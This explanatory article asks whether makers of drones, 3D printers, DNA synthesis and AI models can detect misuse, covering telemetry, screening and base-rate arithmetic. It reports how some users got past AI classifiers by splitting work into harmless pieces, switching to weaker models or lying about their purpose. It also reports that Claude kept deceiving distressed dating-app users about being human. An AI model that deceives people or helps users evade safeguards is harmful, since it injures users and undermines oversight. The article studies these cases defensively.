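# Can makers of general-purpose technology detect misuse of their products?

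## General-purpose products and what their makers can see after a sale

Consumer drones, 3D printers, synthetic DNA and AI models all have many lawful uses, but a small number of buyers use them to cause harm. A supplier's ability to detect this misuse depends a good deal on what information it receives after the sale, which varies greatly between products.

The owner of a desktop 3D printer can disconnect it from every network and print for years from files on a memory card, without the manufacturer receiving any more information from it. According to Bambu Lab's *Security White Paper* (2025), the Chinese company's printers can work "entirely offline", and owners can install software updates from a card. By contrast, an AI model that customers reach over the internet runs on the company's own computers, which receive every request and produce every answer. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT,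 by default keeps logs of the requests and answers that pass between its models and its business customers' software for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

### Makers, products and misuse

A *maker* is the company that develops or supplies a product, whether it sells an object, fills an order or runs a service. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is similarly broad. It sets the rules on liability for defective products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and it covers software and digital manufacturing files as well as physical goods. It also treats a company as a manufacturer if the company presents itself as one by putting its name or trademark on a product.

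A *general-purpose product* has many lawful uses, and the buyer, not the maker, decides how to use it. A drone, for example, can film a wedding or inspect a roof.

*Repurposing*, or misuse, means using a product in a way that is both harmful and forbidden by law or the maker's terms. The user does not have to alter the product. Someone who flies an ordinary drone over a prison wall to deliver drugs has repurposed the drone.

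Unlike misuse, a defect lies in the product itself. Under the directive, a product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts judge this partly by the product's reasonably foreseeable use. A printer that catches fire because of bad wiring is defective even if the user was printing something harmless. Misuse and defects can overlap. Bambu Lab warns that an intruder who gained control of a home printer might cause a fire with it. The intruder would be misusing the printer, but if a security flaw had let the intruder in, the printer might well be defective too. Under the directive's recitals, a third party's exploitation of such a flaw does not reduce the maker's liability (European Union, 2024).

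In an accident, the user means to do something permitted and it goes wrong, as when a gust carries a drone into a crowd.

Makers may also dislike uses that aren't misuse. Bambu Lab added a check to its printers so that they carry out critical commands only from software the company has authorised. The company said it did this for security, because unofficial programs were sending its cloud service huge numbers of anomalous requests every day. It acknowledges that the check also interfered with harmless third-party programs, and after complaints from businesses that run many printers at once, it added a mode in which those programs work normally. An owner who prefers someone else's software may annoy Bambu Lab but isn't misusing the printer, because this harms nobody.

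### How people buy and use the four products

**Consumer drones.** A consumer drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors and a camera, which the pilot flies with a handheld controller and often a phone app. The best-known maker is the Chinese company DJI. DJI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists occasions when the company may receive information, including purchases, activation, software upgrades, requests to unlock a restricted flying area and repairs. According to DJI's *User Guide*, activation requires an email address, a password and the drone's serial number, and the drone also attempts a rough location check, which the user can decline. DJI does not collect flight logs by default. According to DJI (2024), it removed the option to upload them for users in the United States in June 2024, so those logs stay on the controller or a memory card. Drones may also broadcast their identity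 and position by radio, using a system called Remote ID, but the signal goes to nearby receivers, such as those used by the police. What DJI can see also differs by country. *Application Activation and Aircraft Binding*, DJI's guide for software developers, requires users in China to log in at least once every three months and bind the aircraft to an account, while apps elsewhere activate without a login.

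**3D printers.** A desktop 3D printer builds an object in thin layers, usually of melted plastic. The owner designs or downloads a model, and software converts it into a file of instructions for the printer. Bambu Lab's printers can receive this file through the company's cloud service, over a local network, or from a card or USB drive. The company receives the file only if the owner uses the cloud service, and deletes it after 90 days, or after three days if the owner has chosen a more private setting. Creality, another printer company, collects print history and model information from customers who use its cloud printing, according to its *Privacy Policy*. In a 2024 version of its own privacy policy, Bambu Lab promised not to read, analyse or process customers' model files without their permission. A company that keeps such a promise could store a dangerous design for three months without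 knowing it. Some owners would prefer that the company not have their files at all. Geerling (2026), in *Bambu Lab is abusing the open source social contract*, complained that the company was making a constant cloud connection the default, and described cutting a printer off from the internet to stop the company from watching.

**Made-to-order DNA** is a laboratory supply. A researcher who needs a particular gene sends a company its sequence, the string of letters that specifies the molecule, and the company synthesises the DNA and ships it. The company sees the whole sequence because it needs it to make the DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how companies came to use this information to screen orders. Usually, software compares an order with a database of known sequences, and an expert examines the closest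 match. If the match is a sequence of concern (one that could contribute to a dangerous pathogen or toxin), the company investigates the customer before filling the order. DNA transmits no data, so after shipping it the company cannot tell what the customer does with it. Nor can it tell what the customer has bought from other suppliers.

**AI models reached through an API.** Models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude produce text, computer code and other material in response to written requests, or prompts. Businesses mostly reach them through an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model running on the maker's computers. The customer opens an account but never receives the model itself, so each use passes through the maker's computers. (Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone can download them and run them without the maker.) OpenAI's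 logs may contain the prompts, the responses and the verdicts of classifiers, which are programs that sort requests into permitted and suspect. Anthropic usually deletes API traffic within 30 days, but according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it keeps material that its classifiers flag as a violation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

### Four means of control

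*Usage telemetry* is data about a product's use that the maker receives while the product is in use. The prompts an AI company receives are the fullest example, while a printer that reports the status of a cloud job sends its maker much less information.

*Design screening* compares what a customer wants made, such as a DNA sequence or a print file, with a list of dangerous items.

A *know-your-customer check* establishes who a customer is and whether that customer has a legitimate reason to buy.

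A *firmware lock* is a restriction in a device's built-in software that stops the device from doing certain things. The standard example is geofencing, in which a drone compares its position with a map and either warns the pilot about listed areas or does not enter them.

A maker can screen designs and check customers before delivery. Telemetry comes later, when the harm may already be under way. A firmware lock operates inside the device and can work without any connection to the maker.

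### Detection, prevention and attribution

*Detection* means learning that a particular use of a product, or a particular customer's use of it, is or probably is misuse. *Prevention* means stopping the misuse, and *attribution* means establishing who was behind it. A maker that can do one of these may not be able to do the others.

Geofencing can let a manufacturer block misuse without detecting it. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) described how DJI's drones used their GPS receivers to check their location against a map of no-fly zones. If a pilot tried to enter the airspace around an airport, the app gave a warning and the drone would not go in. Nothing in that process requires a message to DJI, so the company might not learn of the attempt. DJI could learn more about legitimate flights in restricted areas. Operators with a good reason to fly there could unlock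 some of these areas by registering a phone number and credit card, and DJI's privacy policy lists the unlocked area among the details the company may receive.

A maker can also detect misuse without identifying the person behind it. Anthropic has a team that investigates misuse of Claude, and the company's *Threat Intelligence* describes detecting, investigating, attributing and disrupting as separate steps. The team works out who is responsible only "where the evidence allows", but Anthropic can ban an account without learning the user's name.

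With drones, the police may find out about an illegal flight first and then ask the maker for help. In an older statement on customer data, DJI said that it considers valid legal requests of this kind case by case, but it has flight data to hand over only if the customer uploaded it or sent the aircraft in. The activation record links a serial number to an email address, so DJI could still help identify a drone's owner even if it had no means of detecting the misuse.

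Detection also does not always require an employee to read what the customer wrote. OpenAI offers some business customers an arrangement called zero data retention, under which it keeps none of their prompts or responses after processing a request. Automated checks still assess each request on its own. But some misuse shows up only across many requests, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, including for customers who previously had zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead previews a system in which software examines related requests together and reports only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's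 staff would know that an account was probably involved in a certain kind of misuse without seeing any of the content. This detection is rather limited, because the company depends on the customer's cooperation for the details.

A maker's legal duties once it knows of misuse are a separate question. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), as summarised by Justia, the US Supreme Court considered an internet provider that had received notice of more than 160,000 alleged copyright infringements by its subscribers. The court held that a provider is contributorily liable for its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, so knowledge alone was not enough. The ruling concerns copyright and should not be assumed to apply to weapons or pathogens, but it shows that a company can know a lot about misuse without being legally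 responsible for it. A company may also hesitate to pass on what it knows. Epstein and colleagues observe that DNA companies can find it difficult to report to law enforcement because of their relationship with customers, who expect their intellectual property to be protected.

### Control after the sale

A maker that detects misuse may not be able to do anything about it. In the recitals to its liability directive, the European Union takes the traditional view that a product normally leaves its manufacturer's control when it goes on the market, but recognizes that digital technology lets manufacturers exercise control for longer. Under the directive, the ability to supply software updates is enough to count as control. But a company may be able to change the software on many devices without knowing anything about what any one of them is doing.

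DJI can restrict some of its drones after they are sold. DJI Susan, an administrator on the company's customer forum, told one owner that they could not activate their drone because DJI had locked its serial number after a report of fraud. DroneDJ (2025) warned that a second-hand drone may face flight limits if its new owner has not bound it to their own account, with further restrictions after a certain number of flights. Both measures depend on the drone's registration, not on how the pilot is using it.

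A printer company can refuse to serve a customer through its cloud, but a disconnected printer still works from a memory card. A DNA company can refuse further orders but has no way to recall DNA it has already shipped. The AI company is in the strongest position because the customer needs its computers for every request, so banning the account ends the customer's access.

| Product | Does the maker see the order? | Does the maker see the use? | Can the maker cut the customer off? |
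|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer drone | The sale, if direct; otherwise an email address and serial number at activation | Rarely; flight logs only if the user supplies them | Partly, by blocking activation or limiting flights |
| 3D printer | The sale, if direct; the design only if the customer prints through the cloud | Cloud jobs only | From the cloud service, but not from offline printing |
| Made-to-order DNA | Yes, including the full sequence | No | From future orders only |
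| AI model through an API | Yes, both the account and each request | Yes, though some agreements restrict what the maker keeps or reads | Yes, by banning the account |

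## Why misuse is hard to tell from ordinary use

A maker can have a lot of information about its customers and still fail to identify the few who misuse the product. There are two general arguments that it must fail. The argument from intent is that a harmful request often looks exactly like a harmless one, because the difference is in what the customer plans to do. The argument from rarity is that misuse is so uncommon that even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent people.

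### The argument from intent

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a use is misuse depends on the user's purpose and circumstances.
2. The maker sees only the request it receives or the object it supplies.
3. The same request or object can serve a harmful purpose or a harmless one.
4. The maker therefore cannot tell misuse from ordinary use.

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that an AI model often lacks the context needed to detect misuse. Its main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only a note telling an employee that a deadline is close and that the details are attached. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model that writes the email is never given. To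 guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing any emails, which would rule out marketing and many other honest uses.

Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so guaranteeing that a model never helps one would mean refusing every bioengineer as well. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later. The problem also arises without malice, since an essay question looks the same whether or not it is the user's homework.

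Misuse of physical goods can also look like ordinary use. A person filming a warehouse roof with a drone may be a surveyor or a burglar, and a laboratory that orders the gene for a snake toxin may be working on an antivenom.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to phishing in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They describe an attack as a chain of tasks: scanning social media, choosing targets, writing the messages, and using stolen passwords to exploit the accounts. They argue that none of the tasks is malicious in itself and that only the attacker's own software contains the information about how they fit together. This is convincing for the first three tasks, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for exploiting someone's account with a stolen password, so a maker might recognise that step as misuse.

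They also consider giving the model more context, such as the user's personal information, and accept that this would make intent easier to judge. But it would break a basic rule of computer security, that a system should have access only to what it needs, and would create a new store of private data for attackers to steal.

The essays are about detecting misuse from the information available to a model, but the company that makes the model has more. The model may have only a single request, while the company can also look at the account's other recent requests, how the customer paid and which other accounts seem to belong to the same person. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and call retrospective monitoring "a far easier technical problem" than building safety into the model, because an analyst can judge an account by hundreds of queries. Sometimes an attack that has already happened, such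 as a disinformation campaign containing the model's text, also gives the analyst evidence of what the user intended. So their argument is strong against checks on a single request but much weaker against investigations of a customer. They added in 2024 that nobody outside the companies had reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

Critics have mostly objected that the essay's title goes too far. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Another essay from the same institute, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, reports the view that some outputs are harmful in themselves and that developers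 can deal with them most efficiently while building the model, but itself finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling.

The two sides may now be fairly close. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan favour a broad set of defences that includes alignment, the training of models to behave as intended. Narayanan and Kapoor still want the main defences against misuse to come later, when an attacker uses what the model produced. For phishing, that means email filters and browser protections. For biology, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their reply to the writer Derek Thompson, recommends better screening of synthetic biology orders, among other measures. But screening leaves another maker with the same problem, because a DNA company has to decide whether a customer wants a gene for a vaccine or a weapon,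 and the order form won't show which. The company's task is easier than the AI developer's in one respect, because it is judging an order for a particular molecule, whereas a question about biology could have almost any purpose.

### Venoms, toxins and magnetometers

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report on operations it had disrupted since December 2025. Several of the cases can be used to test the argument from intent on real customers. In the biological cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, so outsiders can't check its interpretation.

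One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of toxins from several groups of venomous animals, and then to build a system that generated improved versions of them. The stated aim was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. But the atlas covered molecules that paralyse as well as ones that relieve pain, and the system could have produced either. The paralysing ones derive from toxins subject to export controls because they could be used as incapacitating weapons. The researcher had cited articles about how protein design can be used for both good and harm, and the work was part of a state-supported programme.

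A second researcher used Claude to redesign various toxins by computer, again mostly for therapeutic purposes and within a national research programme. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude's help, and the instructions were to keep the descriptions of these molecules vague.

The same evidence can fit both misuse and ordinary use. Anthropic points out that several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon and that doctors now inject tiny amounts of it to treat migraine. A scientist who cites papers on dual use may be planning serious harm or may just be conscientious. Vague progress reports could hide a weapons project or protect unpublished results from rivals.

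Anthropic's classifier for dangerous biology let most of the work in both cases through. The company says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were working scientists studying new compounds. It doesn't claim that either of them meant harm. In May 2026 it banned both accounts for using Claude from a region where it does not offer the service, a rule it could enforce without determining what the research was for.

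Anthropic's conclusion is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. In highly technical dual-use fields, it writes, "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user", so a classifier cannot allow all the beneficial work and also prevent the harm. The company proposes to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to customers vetted through trusted-access programmes. It has its own reasons to favour such programmes, but its admission deserves some weight because it describes a limit of its own product.

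The user may not know the purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If a supplier had asked one of them what an order was for, the scientist might have given an honest but wrong answer.

In the Russian procurement case, a person who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. The items sought included German-made magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand spacecraft-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew. The user said the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work. Someone using the same account was also arranging to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

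Anthropic comments that each request seemed mundane. Purchasing departments everywhere ask for quotes and supplier lists. But in briefings for a director, also written with Claude, the manager openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls, named the controls that applied, and acknowledged that direct supply was blocked. Anthropic concluded that the goods were probably for Russian government and defence customers, although it could not confirm the final customer for some orders.

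This counts against the premise that the maker sees only a request. Anthropic had both the requests and the briefings that explained them. It was also lucky, because it would have had much less evidence if the manager had written the briefings in an ordinary word processor. The German company that made the magnetometers might have seen only an enquiry from a distributor in China.

Changes in how people use AI may give makers more of this context. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably assume that an attacker's own software would connect the separate tasks. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report, the AI carried out or coordinated the steps itself, which leaves a record on the maker's computers of how the steps fit together. However, the report covers only operations that Anthropic found, and an attacker who used Claude for one small step and did the rest elsewhere would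 have been harder to find.

### Requests with few innocent readings

Some requests are much less ambiguous. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A maker doesn't need to know anything else about the customer to recognize a request for such images as misuse.

There are fewer exceptions than there seem to be, though. The list originally included sexual images of people who had not consented, but that example was withdrawn after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether someone consented. Many developers instead refuse to generate any nudity, which prevents this misuse without detecting it. This is practical because refusing nude images inconveniences honest users far less than refusing emails would.

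Some requests fall between the two extremes because an innocent explanation is possible but unlikely. A maker doesn't have to rule out every such explanation, since detection requires only that misuse is probable. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian group, but that its safeguards did less well when the work was split into pieces that looked harmless. Openly malicious users are often not the most dangerous. Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated, and expects more capable actors to have a plausible story ready.

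A user's stated purpose can help to detect misuse, but it is weak evidence. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests how AI models respond to stated purpose by writing three versions of a request for the same task, one benign, one ambiguous and one malicious. The task stays the same because malicious requests in other test sets may also be more technical, and a model could be reacting to that. A good model should help fully with the benign version, give limited help with the ambiguous one and refuse to help with the harm in the malicious one. The researchers also reworded the ambiguous requests and found that small changes in wording often changed how models behaved. A check that depends on phrasing will therefore treat similar customers differently. The test also varies only the stated purpose, which a dishonest user can make up.

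### The argument from rarity

Even if misuse leaves some trace, and a check recognises it most of the time, the rarity of misuse makes the check's flags unreliable. Hardly any customers are malicious, and every check makes mistakes, so a small percentage of errors among a huge number of honest customers will outnumber the correct flags. If nearly everyone flagged is innocent, the maker still doesn't know which customers are malicious and can't reasonably act on a flag.

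How serious this is depends on three quantities. The *sensitivity* of a check is the share of true misuse cases that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate cases that it wrongly flags. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are misuse before anyone checks anything. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines them to give the chance that a flagged case really is misuse:

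chance that a flag is right = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that are both malicious and flagged, and the bottom is the share of all cases that are flagged, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 orders, of which 10 are malicious, and its check flags 97% of malicious orders and 2% of legitimate ones. It will flag about 10 malicious orders and about 20,000 legitimate ones, so the chance that any particular flag is right is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,060.

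People tend to find this surprising because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget the base rate, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. In *Base-Rate Fallacy* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to systems that watch a network for intruders. He introduces it with a medical example, in which a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that most positive results are false alarms.

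Axelsson then imagines a computer system that generates 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which contain traces of two intrusions. Even if the detector recognises all 20, its false-positive rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it recognises a more realistic 70% of them at the same false-positive rate, about 58% of its alarms are real. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if the detector misses nothing. Axelsson expects the person responsible for security to have stopped paying attention by then. He thinks most people would lose faith in a system once half of its alarms were false.

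So for rare misuse, reducing false alarms usually does more good than catching a few more true cases. Konstantin Beznosov, who taught the paper at the University of British Columbia, made this the main conclusion of his *Intrusion Detection* lecture (2012). At the imaginary company, raising the sensitivity from 97% to 100% would catch, on average, less than one extra malicious order, while halving the false-positive rate would spare 10,000 honest customers a false alarm.

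### Adding a second check

The argument from rarity is weak where it assumes that the maker must act on a flag without investigating further. When only one flag in 2,060 is correct, a flag is a bad reason to ban somebody, but it can be a good reason to take a closer look. The check narrows the company's search from a million orders, 10 of them malicious, to about 20,000 that include nearly all of those 10.

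Suppose the company gives the flagged orders a second check, which keeps 95% of the true flags and clears 99% of the false ones. About 9 malicious orders remain among about 200 legitimate ones, so roughly 1 in 23 of the remaining flags is correct, and the company could phone every customer on the list. But if a person does the second check and spends half an hour on each order, 20,000 orders will take 10,000 hours, about six people's work for a year.

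This assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, but often they don't. If both use the same feature of an order, a vaccine laboratory whose order resembles a dangerous virus will fail both. Suppose the second check, applied by itself to all million orders, would wrongly flag 1% of the legitimate ones, or about 10,000. In the worst case, the first check has also flagged all 10,000, so the second check leaves 10,000 false flags instead of 200.

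| Stage | Malicious orders flagged | Legitimate orders flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 9.7 | About 20,000 | 1 in 2,060 |
| After a second check with independent errors | 9.2 | About 200 | 1 in 23 |
| After a second check with fully overlapping errors | 9.5 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |

The decimals are averages over many batches of a million orders. Overlapping errors slightly increase the number of malicious orders that both checks flag, because the ones the first check catches are also easy for the second to catch. This small gain doesn't make up for a fifty-fold increase in false flags. Overlap also does more harm if the company uses the second check to catch orders that the first one missed, because a customer who has disguised an order well enough to pass one check may well pass a similar one too.

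A second check is therefore most useful when it draws on different information. DNA companies do this when they investigate the customer behind a suspicious sequence, because what they learn about the customer is separate evidence from the sequence itself.

The same arithmetic applies to evidence that builds up over many requests. Each flag multiplies the odds of misuse by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 48.5 for the company's first check. A much weaker signal, twice as common among malicious customers as among honest ones, only doubles the odds, but ten such signals multiply them by 1,024 if they are independent. An AI company that can see hundreds of requests from one account may therefore reach a fairly confident judgement even if no single request is conclusive.

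The argument from intent is strongest when malicious and honest customers make the same requests equally often, because the ratio is then one and no number of requests will change the odds. The venom researcher's case may have been close to this. A pharmacologist who asks one question about paralysing toxins will probably ask fifty, and the fiftieth adds very little evidence to the first. The procurement manager's briefings were stronger evidence, since honest purchasing departments rarely describe plans to evade trade controls.

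A maker can also improve its chances of finding misuse by searching where it is more common. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, few enough for an investigator to read through. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. However, this kind of search misses any misuse outside the chosen group, and it puts many honest scientists under suspicion because of where they work.

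### The missing denominator

The calculations above assumed that exactly 10 of the orders were malicious, but no real company knows how many of its orders are. A maker knows how many cases it caught. To work out its sensitivity, it would also need to know how many it missed, and it can't count cases it didn't notice. A company that catches 1,000 misusers has a sensitivity of about 95% if it missed 50 others, but only 1% if it missed 99,000. In both cases it would announce that it had banned 1,000 accounts.

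Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to *Platform Security* (2025), and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). Later editions of *System Trust and Reporting* give 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition), nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

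The increase could mean that misuse had grown, that Anthropic had got better at finding it, or that the service had more users. It could also reflect a change in what the company counted. The two editions from 2025 mention only violations of the Usage Policy as grounds for action against an account. The 2026 editions add violations of the terms of service and of the rules about supported regions. Someone who wrote poetry with Claude from an unsupported country could be among the 11.4 million without having done anything harmful.

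Appeals don't reveal the false-positive rate, which is the share of all legitimate accounts that are wrongly banned. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, about 4% of the appeals and 0.14% of the bans, but it did not give the number of legitimate accounts. Some people who were wrongly banned will have moved to another service instead of appealing, and some who deserved their bans will have appealed. Anthropic's threat reports can't supply a rate either, because the company chooses cases that are notable and new and says that they are not typical.

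A detection rate can be measured by testing the check on cases whose status is already known. Axelsson defines the rate this way, with the tester running the detector on scenarios known to be intrusions and counting the alarms. A maker or an outside auditor can plant such cases among the ordinary ones, as testers have done with orders to DNA companies. They can then calculate the share of cases the check caught, because they know how many they planted, whereas the total number of real misuses is unknown.

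*SITO* (2026) tests a commercial service that screens text for harmful content. It measures the share of harmful messages that the service flags and the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake, then calculates what share of flags would be right if 1%, 5% or 10% of all messages were harmful. Interpreting the results requires this calculation because test sets usually contain far more misuse than real traffic does. If the imaginary company's first check were tested on 1,000 malicious orders and 1,000 legitimate ones, it would flag 970 malicious orders and 20 legitimate ones, so 98% of its flags would be right, compared with 0.05% in the company's ordinary business.

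Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a check catches 9 out of 10 planted cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, by the statistical method that *SITO* uses. False-positive rates are even harder to estimate. In part of the test, the service flagged no harmless messages. A simple calculation would have implied that every flag was right, so *SITO* reports a more cautious figure based on the highest false-positive rate consistent with the data. To be reasonably sure that a check meets Axelsson's standard of 1 false alarm in 100,000, a tester would need to run it on about 300,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

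Planted cases also have to resemble real misuse. A tester can only plant the kinds of misuse that somebody has thought of, and may make them more obvious than a careful criminal would. The venom and toxin cases raise a more basic problem. A tester would first have to decide whether each one counted as misuse, and Anthropic did not claim to know, even though it had the researchers' conversations.

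## Usage monitoring by AI companies and other connected services

An AI company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor customers for as long as they use the service. Software checks individual exchanges for forbidden material and looks for suspicious patterns across an account's activity. Human investigators then examine the cases that seem most serious, sometimes after an outside tip. If they conclude that a customer is misusing the model, the company bans the accounts involved and may warn other companies.

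Most of what outsiders know about usage monitoring comes from the companies that do it. Anthropic gave a lot of detail in its September 2026 misuse report, and OpenAI has published threat reports for more than two years.

### Checks on a single exchange

The quickest check covers a single exchange, meaning a customer's request and the model's answer. A company can use a classifier to block suspect exchanges immediately. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic does this on its most capable models for activities such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk.

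The model may also refuse a request by itself because its developer trained it to. That prevents misuse but doesn't necessarily detect it, since the refusal may not alert anyone at the company.

A classifier's flag can start an investigation. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and resist the immune system. People at Anthropic looked further because they noticed that the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. They then found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists.

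Classifiers don't cover every model equally. In the same month, Anthropic discovered a researcher who had used Claude for several weeks, over thousands of messages, to plan experiments on how a dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this subject on stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help. The classifiers limited the harm, but for weeks they did not lead Anthropic to the researcher.

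A single exchange often doesn't contain evidence of misuse. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people users chatted with. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages in that time, or about 500 per persona. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep chatting. It also recruited real people, about one for every three AI personas, to do things Claude couldn't, such as appear on live video calls.

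Each conversation looked like a legitimate use, either ordinary role-play or a companion app. Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any single conversation. This may slightly understate what its safeguards could have detected. The studio had instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated, and in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning. Some of those users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, yet Claude stayed in character. The instruction alone did not prove deception, because a companion app whose users know they are talking to a machine might use it too. The decisive evidence was the studio's advertising, which would not appear in the conversations a classifier reads.

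### Patterns across an account

Account-level monitoring uses information that no single exchange contains, such as how many requests an account sends, how quickly and from where, and what it has in common with other accounts. Companies can do some of this monitoring without reading the exchanges. Most of the dating studio's accounts belonged to networks that resell access to AI models, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts.

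*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking requests one at a time misses misuse that a user splits into harmless-looking pieces, and that judging the user's requests together is a promising way to catch it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and each technical task looked legitimate on its own.

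Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, and says it eventually did so because the attack was sustained. At its busiest, the group's software was sending several requests a second, far faster than a person could. This automation made the campaign powerful, but it also left a conspicuous record. By the time Anthropic detected the campaign, the group had already got into some of its targets' systems.

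In another case, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The members ran several copies of Claude at once and gave them different jobs, such as writing code or reviewing it.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The members had spread the work over many sessions, and no single session revealed their full intent. They test-fired a guided rocket before Anthropic banned them. The test appears to have failed, because within hours they were asking Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

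The blocked requests themselves should have been a strong signal, because each flag adds to the evidence of misuse. Anthropic has not published the dates of the first block, the rocket test or the ban, so outsiders can't tell whether it was slow to link the blocked requests or the cell worked quickly.

The clearest example of misuse by volume is unauthorized distillation. Distillation, or training one AI model on the answers of another, is a normal technique, but Anthropic forbids other companies from using it to copy Claude without permission. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Many were about programming, and any one of them might have looked like an ordinary request from an engineer.

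Account-level checks depend on the company knowing which activity comes from the same person or group. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, while in another case one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. Misuse can also be mixed in with ordinary activity. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team building software for a swarm of attack drones, but the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

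### What investigators add

Investigators can compare an account's conversations with each other and with outside information, which can give them evidence of intent that a classifier lacks. The propagandist in Bangladesh generated at least 300 false stories for video streams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. A single invented story might have been satire, but the propagandist had named the software "fake_news_3.py" and written that "no one knows the news is fake".

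People also tell Claude who they are. Staff at three Iranian state propaganda institutions hid their locations when they registered, but then repeatedly mentioned them in conversation, along with their employers and roles. Anthropic checked these details against public sources. The company learned a lot here, as it did from the Russian procurement manager's briefings, because the users treated the model as a colleague.

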